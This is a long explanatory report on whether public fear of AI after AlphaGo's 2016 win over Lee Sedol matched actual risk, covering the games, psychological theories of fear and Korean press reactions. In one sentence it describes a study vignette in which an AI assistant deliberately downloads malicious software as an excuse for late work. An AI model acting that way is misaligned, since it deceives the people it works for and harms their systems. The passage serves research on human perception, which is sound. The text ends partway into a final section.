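# Public fear of AI after displays of superhuman skill, and whether it tracks actual risk

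## The 2016 Go match and the question it raises

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program from the London company Google DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the strongest players in the game's history. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, puts the audience at more than 200 million people. A week after the last game, Ariel Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, cited news reports that many South Koreans now feared artificial intelligence (AI) more than before.

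The match is a well-known display of skill, meaning a public event in which a machine outperforms the best humans at a recognised task. Earlier examples include IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and IBM's Watson winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Such events raise the questions of whether they make people afraid and whether that fear rises with the actual risk and is directed at the systems that could do harm. A program that plays Go well threatens nobody, so fear after the match could have been misplaced, or it could have been a sensible reaction to what the result implied about later machines.

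### Go, Korea and the ten-year forecast

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and captures enemy stones by enclosing them. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) puts the number of players worldwide at more than 40 million.

Koreans call Go baduk. The Korea Times (2016) described it as more popular in Korea than anywhere else and repeated a claim that 5 to 10% of the population play regularly. But industry sources cited in The Korea Herald's *AI battle sparks Go wave in Korea* said the country had 10 million players in the 1990s and fewer since. In a 2013 Gallup Korea survey, only 25% of respondents said they knew how to play, and more than half of those played at an elementary level. Korea still had a large professional game, with 317 professionals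 in the Korea Baduk Association, 25 professional tournaments a year and a dedicated channel, Baduk TV, according to Google DeepMind's (2016) announcement of the match. *Learning to Play*, by the computer scientist Aske Plaat (2020), notes that professional players in East Asia enjoy star status and that many people regard the game as a hallmark of human intelligence and creativity.

Computers had mastered chess by looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the positions they reached. This method worked less well in Go, partly because Go has far more possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game in chess, and about 250 and 150 in Go. That gives roughly 10^123 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go. No computer can search them all in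 either game, but chess programmers had a workable rule for scoring a position, so their programs could stop searching early. Nobody had found a good rule for Go, where the value of a stone depends on the stones around it and often on the whole board. The best Go programs played like strong amateurs and beat top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

Specialists therefore forecast that a win over a top professional was about a decade away. Rémi Coulom, the developer of the leading program Crazy Stone, had guessed "maybe ten years" in 2014, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained to Conn that many in the field believed a program would have to break the board into parts, as a human player does, and that this would need some new technique. The reporter Youkyung Lee (2016) found in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI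 at ancient Chinese game* that Go players expected an even longer wait of a few generations. The ten-year figure deserves some caution because it came from individual specialists and from extrapolating the progress of amateur programs, not from a systematic survey. Some researchers had called it too pessimistic before AlphaGo's first result came out.

That first result was a 5–0 win over Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. DeepMind did not announce it until January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper on the program.

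### The match

Lee Sedol, who turned 33 shortly before the match and held 18 international titles, expected to win. On 22 February he predicted a score of 5–0 or 4–1 in his favour, because he thought AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui showed it was slightly weaker than him and it had not had enough time to improve. Several other leading professionals also expected him to win. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reported that on 8 March, after hearing an explanation of the algorithm, he was still confident but thought a 5–0 win less likely. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) admitted that he had taken the invitation for a casual experiment and had underestimated the program.

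Lee Sedol's reading of the October games may have been fair, but AlphaGo had trained for another five months since then. Even DeepMind did not know how strong the program had become against a player of his class. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, told the writer Nina Haikara that the overwhelming feeling at the press conference after the first game was shock.

| Game | Date (2016) | Winner | Moves |
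|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | Lee Sedol | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | AlphaGo | 280 |

The most famous moment of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The DeepMind team, writing for Google after the match, put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but one of its moves changed his mind. Google DeepMind still quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

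AlphaGo had already won the match by the fourth game. Hassabis (2016) reported that day, in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of that game, until Lee found a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. The DeepMind team put the odds of Lee's move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had rated the move as very unlikely and had no good reply ready. The fifth game was close until the end, and Lee resigned after 280 moves.

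"Superhuman" here means better than the best human at a specific task, and implies nothing about other tasks. AlphaGo's win over Lee in Seoul came close to establishing that for Go. Lee had been the leading player of the previous decade, but some 2016 rankings placed others above him. In May 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, three games to none.

### How AlphaGo worked

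AlphaGo combined a search with two neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting many internal weights until their outputs fit examples. The policy network proposed moves. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server until it could predict the human expert's move 57% of the time. They then made a copy play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting its weights towards choices that led to wins, and this copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. They trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, because a network trained on whole games had memorised their outcomes and judged new positions badly. To choose a move, AlphaGo followed many lines of play forward from the current position, at each step favouring moves that had done well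 so far and moves that the policy network rated highly but the search had seldom tried. At the end of each line, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game, and used that average to update its rating of every move along the line. It then played the move that the search had visited most often.

AlphaGo could only play Go. Its input was a Go position, and its output was a move. It could not play chess or hold a conversation, and Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, had to place its stones on the board. It did not learn from Lee during the match, because a handful of games provided too little data. Its training methods were more general, and DeepMind later used a version of them in AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. But in March 2016, Google published DeepMind's view that a machine with the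 full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off.

### What reports call fear

Reports on events like this one use "fear" to mean at least three different things, and examples of all three had appeared before Lee's first move.

Existential fear is fear that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. When the idea of AI taking over the world came up at the press conference on 8 March, Hassabis said that much would depend on how people used AI and that this was many decades away, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

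Realistic threat is a perceived danger to jobs, resources or safety. It is called "realistic" because these stakes are material, whether or not the danger is real. The organisers expected this subject as well. Notes attached to Google DeepMind's announcement include a likely question from journalists about AI replacing humans in jobs.

Identity threat is the sense that a machine's success lowers the worth or distinctiveness of being human. Park Chimoon, vice-chairman of the Korea Baduk Association, hoped that Lee would win and "prove humans' remarkable intelligence and preserve the mysteries of baduk". Lee told reporters that even if he lost, the value of Go would remain intact because the computer would be playing without any understanding of the game's beauty.

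People can have one of these concerns without the others. In a British Science Association survey published the week of the match, 60% of the public feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity, according to Conn. People can estimate, well or badly, the probability that software will take a given job or that AI will kill people. Whether a defeat at Go makes humans less special is a question of value, so there is no measured risk to check it against. A comparison between fear and risk therefore applies mainly to existential fear and realistic threat.

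Fear can also be confused with a belief about risk. Fear is a feeling of alarm at something that seems dangerous, often with bodily signs and an urge to get away. A belief about risk is a judgement of how likely some harm is, and a person can calmly believe that a serious harm is likely. Some poll questions measure only beliefs about technology, which an enthusiast and a terrified person could share. On 28 January 2016, the day after the news of Fan Hui's defeat, YouGov (2016) mentioned the result to 4,389 British adults and asked whether computers would become as intelligent as humans within 100 years.

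Concern reported in a poll is different again, because respondents choose from a pollster's words, their answer commits them to nothing, and they may not have thought about the subject that week. Some people who tick "very concerned" are frightened, while others are expressing a political opinion or giving the answer that seems responsible. A rise in that figure after a match would be evidence that attitudes had changed, but only weak evidence that anyone was frightened.

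### Four tests of tracking

Tracking is how closely fear matches risk, which includes both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. This report uses four tests to assess tracking.

| Test | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Is the fear about as large as the risk warrants? | Someone treats a one-in-a-thousand danger as an even chance. |
| Timing | Does the fear rise when the risk rises? | Worry jumps on the day of a match and fades within a month, while the risk keeps growing. |
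| Object | Does the fear point at what could do the harm? | Someone dreads a program that can only choose Go moves. |
| Ranking | Do people fear the more dangerous systems more? | A champion Go program alarms people more than a faulty program that steers a car. |

The level test is the hardest to apply to an emotion, because alarm can't be converted into a probability. It works better on beliefs, which people can state as numbers, and on behavior, such as paying for protection. The risk is also uncertain, especially for harms that have never happened, so researchers must use substitutes such as expert estimates and incident records.

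Public fear of AI can come late even when people are reasoning well, because they have to learn about a risk before they can respond to it. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, the public heard about it in January 2016, and the large audience came in March. Any danger in the underlying methods predated the broadcast. A viewer who first became worried on 12 March, when Lee lost the third game and with it the match, was reacting to the news.

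Whether a fear passes the object test depends on what exactly the person fears. Fear of AlphaGo itself fails, but fear of what similar learning methods might do if other people used them, or in a system with access to more than a Go board, might pass.

A fear can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose an office worker in Seoul watched the match and began to worry that software would take over her job within ten years. Her fear had a plausible object if she was thinking of learning software in general. Its level might also have been about right, depending on the job. But its timing was poor if her job had been just as exposed the month before. And if she worried about AlphaGo but gave no thought to a more ordinary program that was already doing part of her work, she ranked the two threats incorrectly.

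## Why one demonstration might frighten people: the theories

Nobody was harmed when AlphaGo won, so a viewer who ended up afraid must have inferred something from the result. Appraisal theorists hold that fear follows a judgement, often a quick one, that something threatens what a person cares about and that the person can do little to cope with it. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, apply this to someone whose loan application will be decided by an AI system. The applicant is unlikely to fear the computer, but may well fear the consequences of a refusal. They also give the example of a tiger, which frightens people much less in a zoo than in the wild.

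AlphaGo could only choose Go moves, so its skill posed no direct danger to people watching. Five theories could explain why its win might still make a viewer afraid of AI in general. Researchers developed most of them for other subjects, such as nuclear power or rivalry between human groups, so applying them to a Go match is partly guesswork.

### Availability

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called this shortcut the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter than words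 that have it third.

News can distort judgement in a similar way. The Read the Sequences essay *Availability* recounts a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues. Disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, but participants thought the two killed about the same number. Suicide was twice as common as homicide, but they thought homicide was more common. One likely reason is that people hear more about murders.

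A machine takeover has never happened, so nobody can recall one. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of such events by trying to imagine a story that leads to them, and that an event seems more likely when the story is easy to imagine or compelling. They thought that seeing an overturned car temporarily raises a driver's estimate of the chance of an accident, and that a film about an accidental nuclear war does the same for nuclear war. They based these claims on everyday observation rather than experiments, so the part of the theory that best fits AlphaGo has less evidence than the part about recalling words with a given letter.

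AlphaGo's win also differs from the overturned car in that it was not an example of the harm people fear, so the theory needs an extra step. The match makes it easy to picture a machine that outthinks people, which makes stories about mass unemployment or a takeover easier to imagine, including ones viewers already know from films. Viewers then mistake this ease for likelihood and become alarmed.

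If this is right, fear should be greatest soon after the match and among people who watched it, and it should fade with the memory unless something revives it. A good film should have much the same effect as a real match. The theory also predicts that people will fear some dangers too little. Tversky and Kahneman cite research on flood plains, where people seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from recent floods they had lived through. Someone who judges AI by remembered events may likewise neglect a harm that has no precedent.

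### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

In the psychometric approach, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities and look for patterns in the answers. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes two main groups of qualities. "Dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or deadly, and "unknown" covers those that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year.

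Slovic also explained why the public may react more strongly to an accident that kills nobody than to a train crash that kills many. A train crash happens in a familiar system and reveals little about the chance of a worse one. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may suggest that the operators do not understand or control their machine. If so, it has high signal value, meaning that people take it as a sign of wider or future danger. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania had no immediate victims, but it led to stricter rules and higher costs for the whole American nuclear industry.

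AlphaGo's win could have had signal value because the program was new, arrived years ahead of forecasts, and surprised both professional players and its own makers. A viewer could conclude that similar programs would also surprise their makers, perhaps in settings where a surprise would be dangerous.

The theory therefore predicts that fear depends on how unfamiliar and uncontrolled a system looks, not on the damage it has done. It also predicts that fear of a kind of machine falls as people get used to it. A chess program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign of danger. One weakness is that Slovic's examples are accidents, whereas AlphaGo did what its makers wanted. A reactor that produced more electricity than expected would probably not frighten anyone. The theory can explain fear of AlphaGo only if viewers saw the program's success as a loss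 of human control.

### Social amplification

Engineers usually define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Public concern often departs from this figure, and some events that do little physical damage cause great alarm and social harm. The theory of the social amplification of risk, which dates from 1988, attributes much of the difference to how information travels. Most people learn about a hazard from journalists, officials, scientists, campaigners or friends rather than from direct experience. Each of these sources can amplify the message by repeating it, dramatising it or arguing about it in public. They can also damp it by reassuring people or ignoring the event. The public's response then has effects of its own, such as new laws or lost sales, which become news in turn.

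In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how public alarm can reinforce itself, a process they called an availability cascade. Suppose a few people express alarm about a new technology. Others know little about it, so they take this alarm as evidence and repeat it. Some people with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to look ignorant or uncaring. Each mention makes the danger easier to recall, so more people become alarmed. Activists, companies or politicians who benefit from the alarm can deliberately start a cascade or keep one going.

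What people fear about AI may also depend on who leads the public debate. Kieslich and colleagues expect scientists and the media to lead the debate about AI in medicine and businesses to lead the one about recruitment, with different threats prominent in each. The assumption is plausible, but they did not test it.

Many sources amplified the match in Seoul, including the press and Korea's Go channel. Some speakers played down the threat, as Hassabis did when the idea of an AI takeover came up at a press conference. The theory predicts that a modest achievement with dramatic coverage will frighten more people than a greater one that only specialists hear about, and that fear will be higher where journalists dwelt on threats.

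AlphaGo's history offers a rough test. If coverage drives the public response, the March match against Lee Sedol should have caused a much bigger reaction than the January news of Fan Hui's defeat. But Lee was a much stronger player than Fan, so the greater feat could also explain a bigger reaction. A clean test would need two equally impressive feats with very different amounts of coverage.

### Overgeneralisation from a hard task

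A person who can beat a Go champion is probably also good at planning and concentrating. Viewers who judged AlphaGo as they would judge a person could conclude that it had broad abilities, and so could take their jobs or escape control. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), a position paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that both experts and laypeople tend to use their own experience of being human as a template when they face an opaque technology.

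In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise about large language models, the type of program behind ChatGPT. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which a person who has seen one answer predicts how the model would answer another question. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

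For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs likely to change beliefs, so their 18,972 responses were weighted towards such pairs. The program's predictions suggest that people generalise between related subjects, such as chemistry and metabolism, but not from a television sitcom to arithmetic. On average, the program predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change a belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. These results count against the simplest form of the theory, in which one impressive success makes a machine seem good at everything.

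They also found that people can become overconfident about the strongest models. Of the eight models they tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, it narrowly came last because people were too sure it would be right.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) looks more closely at tasks that people find hard. In its model, the chance of solving a problem rises with the solver's ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. Suppose a strong solver gets 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 90% and 10%. An observer at first thinks a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table shows what the observer should believe after seeing one result.

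| Result | Chance that the solver is strong |
|---|---|
| Success on an easy problem | 52% |
| Success on a hard problem | 86% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% |

Success on a hard problem and failure on an easy one are therefore the most informative results. This reasoning works well for people. It goes wrong for AI if the observer assumes that problems are hard for a machine because they are hard for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux call this assumption human projection and write it as:

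perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the observer correctly judges how hard a task is for AI, and at 1 the observer relies entirely on how hard it is for people.

Researchers tested an August 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% of them right and did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. In the experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, on average giving it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest and 65% of solving the hardest.

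Participants then saw one success or failure on another problem and could revise a prediction. The paper's estimates imply that a success on a hard problem raised their confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

The way an AI was presented also affected people's choices. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI. The AI was better than humans only at the hard problems. When it had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both hard and easy problems. When it appeared as a nameless "black box", 15% did. AlphaGo had a name and a person to place its stones, which may have made it seem more like a human player.

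Other experiments give the theory mixed support. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on four topics and estimate the scores of another person or an AI system. The people and AI systems were similarly accurate on each topic, but participants expected an AI's abilities to be more closely linked across topics than a person's, even after seeing its actual scores.

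Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When participants finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI, they began the next with 3 to 4 points more. But within each task, they changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Such cautious revision makes it harder to explain a sudden scare after one match, unless people treat a spectacular public event differently from routine feedback.

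Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected an AI's mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones, but did not find this effect. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool that made mistakes when drawing either simple or complex diagrams, then had them bid for the chance to use it. The average bid was 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not test successes, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to an impressive win.

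Projecting human qualities onto AI could even make people less afraid, because someone who expects a machine to make human choices may also expect it to show human restraint. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, and their predictions were closer to what people had chosen than to what the model chose.

These experiments measured beliefs about competence, predictions of choices or willingness to use AI, but not fear. A viewer can believe that AlphaGo has broad abilities without believing that it is dangerous. If overgeneralisation does cause fear, the fear should depend on how hard the task is for humans, and it should fall when the machine makes a silly mistake or when viewers learn that it can do only one thing. AlphaGo's mistake in the fourth game might therefore have calmed some viewers.

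### Social identity

Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s to explain conflict between human groups. People get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. When a rival group wins at something their group values, they feel diminished. They may then try to regain the lead, find fault with the rival's victory or decide that other qualities matter more.

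This theory applies to the Go match only if viewers think of humans as their group and AI as a rival. The format encouraged this by setting one human against one machine at a game that many people treated as a mark of intelligence. AlphaGo's win would then lower the standing of humans in general, and viewers would feel an identity threat. Lee's remark before the match that a computer could not understand the beauty of Go is the kind of response the theory predicts, because it shifts attention from winning to a quality that the machine lacks.

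The theory therefore predicts that after a defeat, people will place more value on traits such as creativity, warmth or moral judgement. The effect should be strongest among Go players, who have the most at stake. Koreans, however, may have seen Lee as a representative of Korea and AlphaGo as the product of a foreign company. In that case, the theory predicts wounded national pride and a wish to catch up, neither of which requires fear of machines.

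The theory also explains little about fears of unemployment or extinction. Intergroup threat theory, a later development, covers these as realistic threats, which it separates from symbolic threats to a group's values and identity. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022) applied it to medical care in *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* They told 446 people that surgical robots were as accurate as human specialists, then described treatment by a human surgeon, a surgeon assisted by AI or an autonomous AI system. On a five-point scale, willingness to accept the treatment averaged 4.47 for the human, 3.85 for the assisted surgeon and 3.40 for the autonomous system. People were also more nervous about the autonomous system, but this nervousness accounted for only 17% of the drop in willingness.

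In a second experiment with 330 people, Zhou and colleagues compared reasons for this reluctance. Worries about privacy, and about a system that ignores a patient's individual condition, mattered more than worries about doctors' jobs. A perceived threat to the country's health care system had no clear effect. These results fit poorly with a theory based on the standing of groups, although patients have personal concerns that someone watching a Go match does not.

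The theory may better explain why people generalize from one program to all AI, since people often see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 684 people to read about an assistant called Ezal. In one version, Ezal deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was human. This suggests that a single case can affect people's view of all AI, although this case involved wrongdoing and AlphaGo had done nothing wrong.

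### Where the theories disagree

The match in Seoul was vivid, unfamiliar and heavily covered, and it involved a difficult task that many people valued. A rise in fear in March 2016 would therefore fit all five theories. Researchers can more easily tell the theories apart by looking at what happens later and by comparing groups or events.

| Theory | What should increase fear | What should happen later | What would count against it |
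|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | A vivid event that makes a harmful future easy to imagine | Fear fades with the memory | Fear stays high for years without reminders |
| Psychometric account | A new system that seems poorly understood or out of control | Fear falls as the system becomes familiar | Familiar systems cause as much fear as new ones |
| Social amplification | Frequent or dramatic coverage | Fear rises and falls with coverage | Similar feats cause similar fear despite very different coverage |
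| Overgeneralisation | Success at a task that humans find hard | Fear falls after an obvious failure at an easy task | Fear is just as high among people who know the machine can do only one task |
| Social identity | Defeat at something the group prizes | People place more value on other human traits | Go players react no more strongly than people who do not care about Go |

Fear that fades within a month would fit availability, but also social amplification if newspapers lost interest at the same time. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare people who watched the match and then avoided the news with people who missed the match but read a lot about it. They could also tell some viewers that AlphaGo could only play Go. This should reduce fear from overgeneralisation, but reduce fear from identity threat less, because a human champion has still lost.

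More than one theory may be right. Social amplification describes how a message reaches people but not why it frightens them, which availability could explain.

### When a shortcut is reasonable

The mental shortcuts in these theories can be sensible responses to limited information. Tversky and Kahneman described availability as a valid clue to frequency, because common events are generally easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. Similarly, Dreyfuss and Raux see human projection as a natural default for people who know little about how AI works. Raux told Zaino in *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* that people overreact both when AI succeeds at hard tasks and when it makes mistakes on easy ones. He and Dreyfuss could show this for school mathematics because they had ChatGPT's results on every problem, but viewers in 2016 had no such record for AlphaGo's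 successors.

A surprising event can also justify a large change of mind. Suppose an observer in early 2016 thought there was a 20% chance that AI was advancing much faster than specialists believed. The observer gave AlphaGo a 50% chance of beating Lee if AI was advancing that fast, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. After AlphaGo won, Bayes' rule would raise the 20% estimate to about 71%. More fear would then be reasonable if faster progress also meant more danger. The numbers are invented, and how much the win revealed about AI progress in general depends on how far AlphaGo's methods would carry over to other tasks.

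This defence does not cover every kind of fear. An observer who has learned something from the match should keep the new estimate after the excitement fades, so a scare that disappears within weeks looks more like an effect of availability. The hundredth report of the same result contains no new evidence, so it should not make anyone more afraid. But people can also react too little. If viewers revised their beliefs as cautiously as the participants studied by Biswas and colleagues, many would have learned less from the match than they should have.

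## Interviews and press coverage around the matches

Interviews and newspaper articles from March 2016 record some people's reactions to AlphaGo's win, including fear, in their own words. They are less useful for judging how common that fear was.

### Interviews with 22 people

*Us vs. Them* (2017), a paper in human-computer interaction, reports interviews with 22 people about the match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo. The researchers wanted to learn how views of AI changed during the match, and they looked for people of different ages, genders and occupations.

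Participants tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a person. They gave it human qualities but also treated it as alien, which set it apart from the ordinary computers they knew. They dreaded that it would one day threaten their existence. The researchers described the relationship between people and AI as confrontational and urged their field to prepare for it.

This way of talking fits social identity theory. But the match format may have prompted it, and the same people might have described a translation program differently. Lee, who had good reason to see AlphaGo as an opponent, later used similar language. Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that in 2024 he recalled that the program had no sense of rhythm and played so well that it created "a sense of alienation".

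It is harder to tell what participants meant by a threat to their existence. Fear of AlphaGo itself would fail the object test, but they may have used its name to mean more capable systems that might follow. People seldom draw this distinction in conversation. Some participants may mainly have disliked the idea of a machine being smarter than they are, which is closer to identity threat.

A sample of 22 people can show which views exist, but it is too small to measure accurately how common they are. If one person in ten holds a view, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 22 randomly chosen people will hold it. But if half the participants had expressed a fear, the true share in the population could plausibly have been anywhere from 31 to 69%, even assuming a random sample, which interview studies rarely have. The researchers were also studying technophobia, so worries were likely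 to come up. They had no comparison group of people who had missed the match, so they could not separate its effect from that of films, earlier news or the interview itself.

### Gloom in Seoul

On 1 March, before the first game, Korean journalists Lee and Park (2016) wrote in *Human vs Artificial intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, that a crushing win for Lee Sedol would bring relief to people who felt "increasingly uneasy" about AI. But in Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, a Korean Go player who was a philosophy student at the time recalls a country "abuzz with excitement" on the day of the first game.

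Lee's defeat that day changed the mood, at least among Go enthusiasts. Jeong Ahram, lead Go reporter for the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, told New Scientist that the night had been "very gloomy" and that many people drank alcohol. Gizmodo's *AlphaGo’s Domination Has South Korea Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* repeated the remark, along with Korean headlines about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a spreading AI "phobia". Its writer thought people were most troubled by the apparent intuition and creativity of AlphaGo's moves.

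Gloom and drinking suggest sadness more than fear. Supporters behave much the same way when their national team loses. A Go reporter also mostly meets people who care about Go. The headlines are more direct evidence of fear, but a headline about "phobia" is an editor's summary of other people's feelings.

Some of the English-language coverage also repeats the same evidence. *Now it's personal*, a later South China Morning Post retrospective on the match, repeated Jeong's remark and the "horrifying evolution" headline, both taken from New Scientist. Conn likewise relied on news reports for the claim that many South Koreans now feared AI more. Two of these three articles drew on one story and the third may have too, but a reader could mistake them for three independent reports that South Koreans were frightened.

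Journalists also have reasons to prefer dramatic quotes. A reporter will probably quote the most worried person they interview about a Go match, and an editor will look for the strongest phrase for the headline. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that South Korea was "freaking out", but in the article called it a "mild existential crisis". Such coverage probably overstates how frightened the public was, but it can still show that some people were frightened and what they feared.

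People's behavior after the match also suggests fascination. Gizmodo cited a Korea Herald report that adults and children were flocking to Go academies, and Google Korea wrote that sales of Go boards had surged, though Google had an interest in giving a positive account. Someone who worries about AI might still buy a Go board, so these reports are only evidence against the idea that the defeat put Koreans off the game.

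Identity threat appears most clearly in a column published a month later by UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan. The columnist recalled that Descartes and Pascal had considered thought to be what makes humans distinctive, and wrote that the match had shown that thinking might no longer be unique to humans. The columnist proposed turning to literature and art, arguing that only humans have feelings. Social identity theory predicts this response, which resembles Lee's remark before the match about the beauty of Go.

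### The audience as judges

Kim Ji-yeon, a researcher in science and technology studies at Korea University, interprets the audience's role differently in *AlphaGo Case Study* (2017), treating the match as an extended form of the Turing test.

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to avoid defining intelligence. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine that claims to be human. If the interrogator cannot tell the machine from the person, the machine passes.

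In Kim's version of the Turing test, AlphaGo is the machine, Lee is the human witness, and the whole audience is the interrogator. Moves on a Go board replace the conversation. Lee helps the audience by drawing out AlphaGo's peculiarities, and professional players guide the audience by explaining the games on air. Kim follows the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued that the Turing test is a way of deciding who belongs to a community. AlphaGo had already proved its strength against Fan Hui, so in Kim's view the match in Seoul was mainly about whether people would recognise it as a worthy participant.

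Kim's evidence is what commentators and players said during the five games. In the first game, a commentator called AlphaGo's play uneven and not at all human. In the second, the same commentator said humans found it hard to grasp the intentions of "Al-sabeom", roughly "Master Al". Two commentators on the third game thanked AlphaGo for another lesson. After the match, the Korea Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary certificate of the ninth dan, the top professional rank, which no machine had received before. Kim writes that nobody thought this inappropriate.

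Commentators also began to speak of themselves as "humans". As AlphaGo kept winning, they became less willing to call a move good or bad and said instead that it looked fine "to human eyes". Lee, too, often used the word in interviews. Kim takes this as a sign that people had started to look at humans and AI from outside both, and had accepted AlphaGo as different from humans but comparable to them.

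The speakers in Kim's examples set humans apart from AlphaGo, as the participants in *Us vs. Them* did, but they mostly sound respectful. Kim also mentions confusion, and questions about whether people could control AI or would lose their jobs to it. But Kim concludes that the differences between human and machine intelligence are good news, because they make the two more likely to complement each other. Talking about AlphaGo as a separate kind of being is therefore weak evidence of fear unless the speaker also expresses fear.

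The comparison with Turing's test is strained because Turing's interrogator does not know which player is the machine, whereas everyone watching in Seoul knew. People may also have said "humans" only because one of the players was not human. Professional Go players were best able to admire AlphaGo's moves, so viewers who could barely follow the game may not have shared their admiration.

Kim's material also bears on whether silly mistakes make a machine less frightening. In the fourth game, one commentator dismissed a move by AlphaGo as beginner's play and "not Go", and Lee thought the program had behaved as if it had a bug. Its bad moves still puzzled commentators in the fifth game. The association awarded AlphaGo the certificate anyway, so these errors evidently did little harm to its standing among professionals. It is unclear whether they reassured anyone else.

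### The "AlphaGo shock" and the funding plan

Koreans soon called the reaction the "AlphaGo shock". In May 2026, Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* still used the term to introduce two famous players at a public talk.

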